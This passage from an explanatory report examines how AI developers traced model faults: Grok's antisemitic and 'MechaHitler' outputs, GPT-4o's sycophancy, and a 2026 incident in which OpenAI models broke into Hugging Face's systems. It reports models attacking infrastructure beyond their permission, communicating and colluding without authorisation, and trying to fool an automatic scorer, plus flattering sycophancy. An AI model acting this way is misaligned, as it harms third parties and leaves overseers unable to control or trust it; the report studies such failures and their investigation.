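Later faults in Grok 4, which xAI released that week, make it harder to separate the model from its surroundings. xAI found that when someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and sometimes answered "MechaHitler", because the earlier posts had become a joke online. In a second post, Willison (2025) reports that xAI responded by changing the prompt again. Grok 4 also tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although its system prompt didn't tell it to. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the prompt in that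 case but also promised "a fix to the underlying model", so it evidently didn't think better instructions were a complete repair.

### Which faults had a change that could be reversed?

None of the three cases has one isolated change whose reversal is known to have removed the whole fault. The Grok case comes closest.

| Fault | What the developer reversed | What happened | What the reversal couldn't separate |
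|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | The Nerdy personality | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 but rose in GPT-5.5 | The reward and the reused answers |
| Flattery | The whole April update | The worst of it ended, but some sycophancy remained | The changes to feedback, memory and data |
| Antisemitic posts | Three instructions and the code that supplied them | The outburst ended | The three instructions, the public prompt change and other repairs |

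xAI had an advantage because its suspects were lines of text. An engineer can delete one line, ask the same model the same questions and restore the line, all in an afternoon. OpenAI would have had to train GPT-4o several more times to separate the changes in the April update. Developers can therefore find causes in deployment much more easily than in training. If published investigations name a prompt more often and more confidently than they name a reward, this may only reflect how cheap the experiments are.

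In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report, names causes in training, evaluation and deployment, so there was no single change to reverse. Training had reinforced some cheating, and OpenAI believes that the models' unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which they were allowed to work together. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article that quotes the technical report, adds that the company had trained the main model to be persistent. The evaluation gave the models some tasks that may have been impossible and a great deal of time to work on them. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products, and its staff were slow to act on early warnings. *Brief independent investigation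 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, also emphasises the impossible tasks, as well as the models' interest in fooling the automatic scorer and their inclination to help one another. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. This shows that the deployment context made a very large difference, but not that the training was sound, and the action plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes changes to pretraining and reinforcement learning as well as to security.

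### Developers as their own investigators

Each of these explanations comes from the company that made the faulty model. This is partly unavoidable because outsiders don't have the rewards, the training data or the intermediate versions. But a company also decides which experiments to run and which causes to mention, and some causes are more embarrassing or expensive than others. For xAI, which was releasing a new model that week, a fault in old code was more convenient than a fault in how it trains models. That is a reason to want the figures from its ablations, though it doesn't make its explanation false.

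Journalists have disputed one part of OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. The company wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy before the release. But three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Khaleej Times' version of a New York Times investigation. The two accounts might both be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but they suggest different causes. In OpenAI's account, the company lacked a test that would have revealed the fault, whereas in the employees' account, people had recognised the fault and managers released the model anyway, which a better test might not have prevented.

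In May 2025, after Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked what checks the company had introduced and whether its tests before the July update had shown warning signs. If the promised review failed or never took place, the three bad instructions are only part of the explanation.

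Outsiders can check some kinds of explanation better than others. The New York Times could test the effect of Grok's prompts because xAI sells access to the model and old prompts were available. People outside OpenAI can count the goblins in ChatGPT's answers, but they can't test the Nerdy reward, so they have to trust the company about how it scored them.

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the Hugging Face incident and gave them more than a thousand unedited transcripts. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But they had only six days at the company, they concentrated on one week in July, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published. Their remit didn't cover the earlier events in training, so they couldn't check OpenAI's account of how training contributed. Forlini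 (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report doesn't include the prompt the company gave the models.
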